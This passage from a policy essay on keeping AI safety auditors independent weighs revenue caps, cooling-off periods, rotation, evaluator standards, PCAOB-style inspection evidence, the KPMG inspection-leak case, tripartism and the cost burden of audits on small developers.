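A limit on revenue also misses other kinds of dependence. METR would pass because it takes no fees, yet it needs access to the companies' models. Accenture would pass too, because even all of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to spend over five years would come to $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's yearly revenue of roughly $70 billion. Its other business with Anthropic would still give it a conflict of interest. A limit is useful for small firms that depend on audit fees, but it needs to be combined with a ban on other significant business with the companies they audit.

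### Cooling-off periods and rotation

A cooling-off period is a minimum wait before someone can move between an auditor and a company it audits. It makes a future job less valuable as a reward for leniency, and it keeps former employees from assessing their own work. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it.

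Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for a different purpose, to stop evaluators from taking one company's secrets to another. If both kinds applied, someone who had just evaluated Anthropic could join neither Anthropic nor its competitors for a year or more. The field already struggles to recruit, and these limits might leave few people willing to take the job unless the evaluation organization or a common fund paid them during the wait.

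Replacing auditors after a fixed term, known as rotation, limits how close they can get to a client but loses the expertise they have built up. Suppose an auditor catches 50% of serious faults in its first year with a developer, 65% in its second and 80% in every later year. Over six years, a single auditor catches an average of 72.5%, while two successive auditors serving three years each average 65%. On these figures, rotation is worthwhile only if the long-serving auditor would hide more than about a tenth of what it found.

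Rotation also does little if the developer still chooses the replacement, as Gujarat's experience with a three-year limit suggests. American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years but let the audit firm stay. AI evaluation firms could likewise rotate the person leading each evaluation, which would preserve the firm's knowledge of the developer's systems but would not reduce its wish to keep the client.

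### A standard for evaluators, and a licence

In December 2025 METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which published minimum conditions called AEF-1. Under the standard, payment can't depend on the results, and evaluators should be free to choose their methods. They should also disclose who they are, what they examined, what access they had, what they couldn't publish and any conflicts of interest.

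SecureBio reported in an AEF-1 disclosure that it had four days with Astra. This let readers judge how much weight to give the results, but it didn't get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this. Evaluators could jointly refuse to work under bad conditions, but developers could then turn to evaluators who hadn't adopted the standard.

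Accreditation would give auditors a credential they could lose. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in subjects such as biosecurity. They also propose training university researchers, which could increase the number of qualified people without ties to AI companies.

However, certification didn't stop Gujarat's auditors from reporting falsely. The threat of losing a licence deters an auditor only if somebody is likely to discover the lie.

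### Does auditing the auditors work?

The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to catch bad audits of listed companies' accounts, after Enron and other companies collapsed in accounting scandals. The board sets standards for audit firms, inspects some of their audits and can punish the firms. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

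The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits a company registered with American regulators, including foreign firms, but some governments have refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* used these refusals to test whether inspection improves audits, comparing auditors open to inspection with auditors whose governments kept inspectors out.

Auditors open to inspection did better on three measures. They warned more often that a client might go out of business, they reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls more often, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups showed no visible difference before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the inspected auditors had been better all along. The improvement also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator, so a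 second inspector seems to have helped there.

One of the three measures, auditors' warnings that a client may fail, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared common measures with the faults that PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Several of the measures worked well, but audits that included such a warning were more likely to have faults, perhaps because some auditors use the warning to protect themselves instead of doing the work. The other two measures still support the conclusion that inspection helps.

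Shroff's *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* studied foreign companies that were not under American regulation but shared an auditor with companies that were. Their financial reports also improved after the PCAOB inspected the auditor. This suggests that inspection changes how an auditor works in general, not only how it treats the clients it expects inspectors to check.

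How often audit firms are inspected also seems to matter. The PCAOB inspects the firms with the most listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. *The unintended consequences of the frequency of PCAOB inspection* (2016) found that more frequent inspection led to more rigorous decisions among small and midsize firms.

The published inspection reports are less useful for telling good auditors from bad. Zhang and Gunny, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, found that when an audit firm on the three-year inspection schedule received a seriously deficient report, its clients were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. For firms inspected every year, which include the largest, the results conflicted, and the reports didn't seem to distinguish better auditors from worse.

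An AI version could check a much larger share of audits. Suppose an auditor would gain $1 million by signing a false report, and a repeat audit has a 50% chance of exposing it. If the public body repeats one audit in ten, the chance of exposure is 5%, and the penalty has to exceed $20 million to deter fraud. If there are only five or ten frontier audits a year, the body could repeat them all, and a penalty above $2 million would be enough. The difficulty would be finding enough experts to repeat them.

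### How KPMG got the inspection lists

The inspector can also be compromised. KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, had done poorly in PCAOB inspections. In 2015 it hired a member of the PCAOB's inspection staff, who brought confidential information about which KPMG audits would be inspected. Another former PCAOB employee joined KPMG and helped obtain later lists from a colleague still at the PCAOB. KPMG staff could then review the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors saw them.

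A KPMG partner who had heard about a coming inspection reported the scheme in early 2017. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and admitted the facts in an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the agency that oversees the PCAOB. The order also covered cheating by KPMG auditors on training exams.

A cooling-off period would have delayed the two employees' moves to KPMG, but it would not by itself have stopped the leaks from the person still at the board. An inspector could make such leaks less useful by choosing audits at random shortly before each visit and telling as few people as possible. An AI oversight body would be especially exposed, because it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers.

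The case also shows that a firm's inspection results can improve while the rest of its work stays the same, if the firm knows which audits the inspectors will see. The studies of foreign auditors are less vulnerable to this problem because they measured quality from companies' financial reports and auditors' opinions instead of inspection results.

### The PCAOB in 2026

In June, PCAOB chair Demetrios Logothetis set out plans to revamp the inspection programme and a new standard for how audit firms control their own quality (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August, the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

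The PCAOB split its enforcement division into five specialised units on 10 November, including one for "Super Intelligence", according to Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*. The PCAOB oversees accounting firms, so the change doesn't make it an inspector of AI safety evaluators. The SEC has also formed a unit to investigate financial reporting and the quality and independence of audits, according to Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* (2026).

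It is too early to tell whether these changes will weaken or improve inspections. But a public body's leaders can change its priorities fairly quickly, so future inspections may not have the same results as the past ones that were studied.

### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Adding inspectors above inspectors never quite solves the problem, because somebody still has to watch the one at the top. In "Tripartism: Regulatory Capture and Empowerment" (1991), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding an outsider instead. They thought regulation works best when regulators and companies cooperate over many years, but that the same long relationships make capture more likely. They didn't want to end the cooperation, so they proposed giving a public-interest group three powers:

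- It could see all the information that the regulator has.
- It would have a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company.
- It could sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

For example, a consumer group would receive the full audit of an AI model and attend the talks about what the developer had to fix. If the regulator overlooked a breach, the group could take the developer to court. Suppose the breach is worth 10 to the developer, persuading the regulator to ignore it would take favours worth 6, and silencing the group would cost another 5. Doing both would cost the developer 11, which is more than the breach is worth.

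Ayres and Braithwaite worried that companies could capture the group too, for instance by winning over its leaders. They proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that another could replace a captured one. They also wanted the group's ordinary members to see the information, which would make it harder for leaders to hide a deal. They recognised that an overzealous group could instead block sensible compromises.

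Giving all the group's members open access would be dangerous in AI safety, because an unredacted audit might explain how to get around a filter on biological weapons. A regulator could restrict such details to a few vetted experts from the group, but the other members would then be less able to check what those experts had agreed to. The regulator could safely share procedural findings, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised, with many more people.

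There is some evidence that advocacy groups notice what official testers miss. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST regularly tested face recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for everyone. That changed after Gender Shades, an audit associated with the Algorithmic Justice League. It then emerged that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

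None of the main AI arrangements gives a public-interest group all three powers. In Illinois, for example, only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the audit rules. An office inside the regulator that represents the public is a weaker alternative because the regulator's leaders can close it, as the PCAOB's plans for its investor advocate show. A right to sue written into law is harder to take away.

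### Could audits protect the largest developers from competition?

Some audit costs don't shrink with the size of the company. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue pays 0.02% of it, while one with $50 million pays 20%. Large developers might therefore welcome a strict audit rule for the reason Stigler gave, that it would keep competitors out. Desai also warns that smaller companies may be unable to afford the process.

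Exempting small companies reduces this danger. The Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which a $10 million audit would cost at most 2% of revenue. But an exemption based on revenue could exclude a small company with a dangerous model. Exempt companies might also need audits to attract customers or get insurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

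A common fund could deal with much of the cost problem as well as the auditor's dependence on its client. If developers with combined revenue of $100 billion each paid 0.1% of their revenue into a fund, it would raise $100 million. The company with revenue of $50 million would contribute $50,000, and the fund could pay for its $10 million audit if its model was dangerous enough to need one. Large developers would object to paying for their competitors' audits, but the fund would remove one way they could use safety rules to keep those competitors out of the market.
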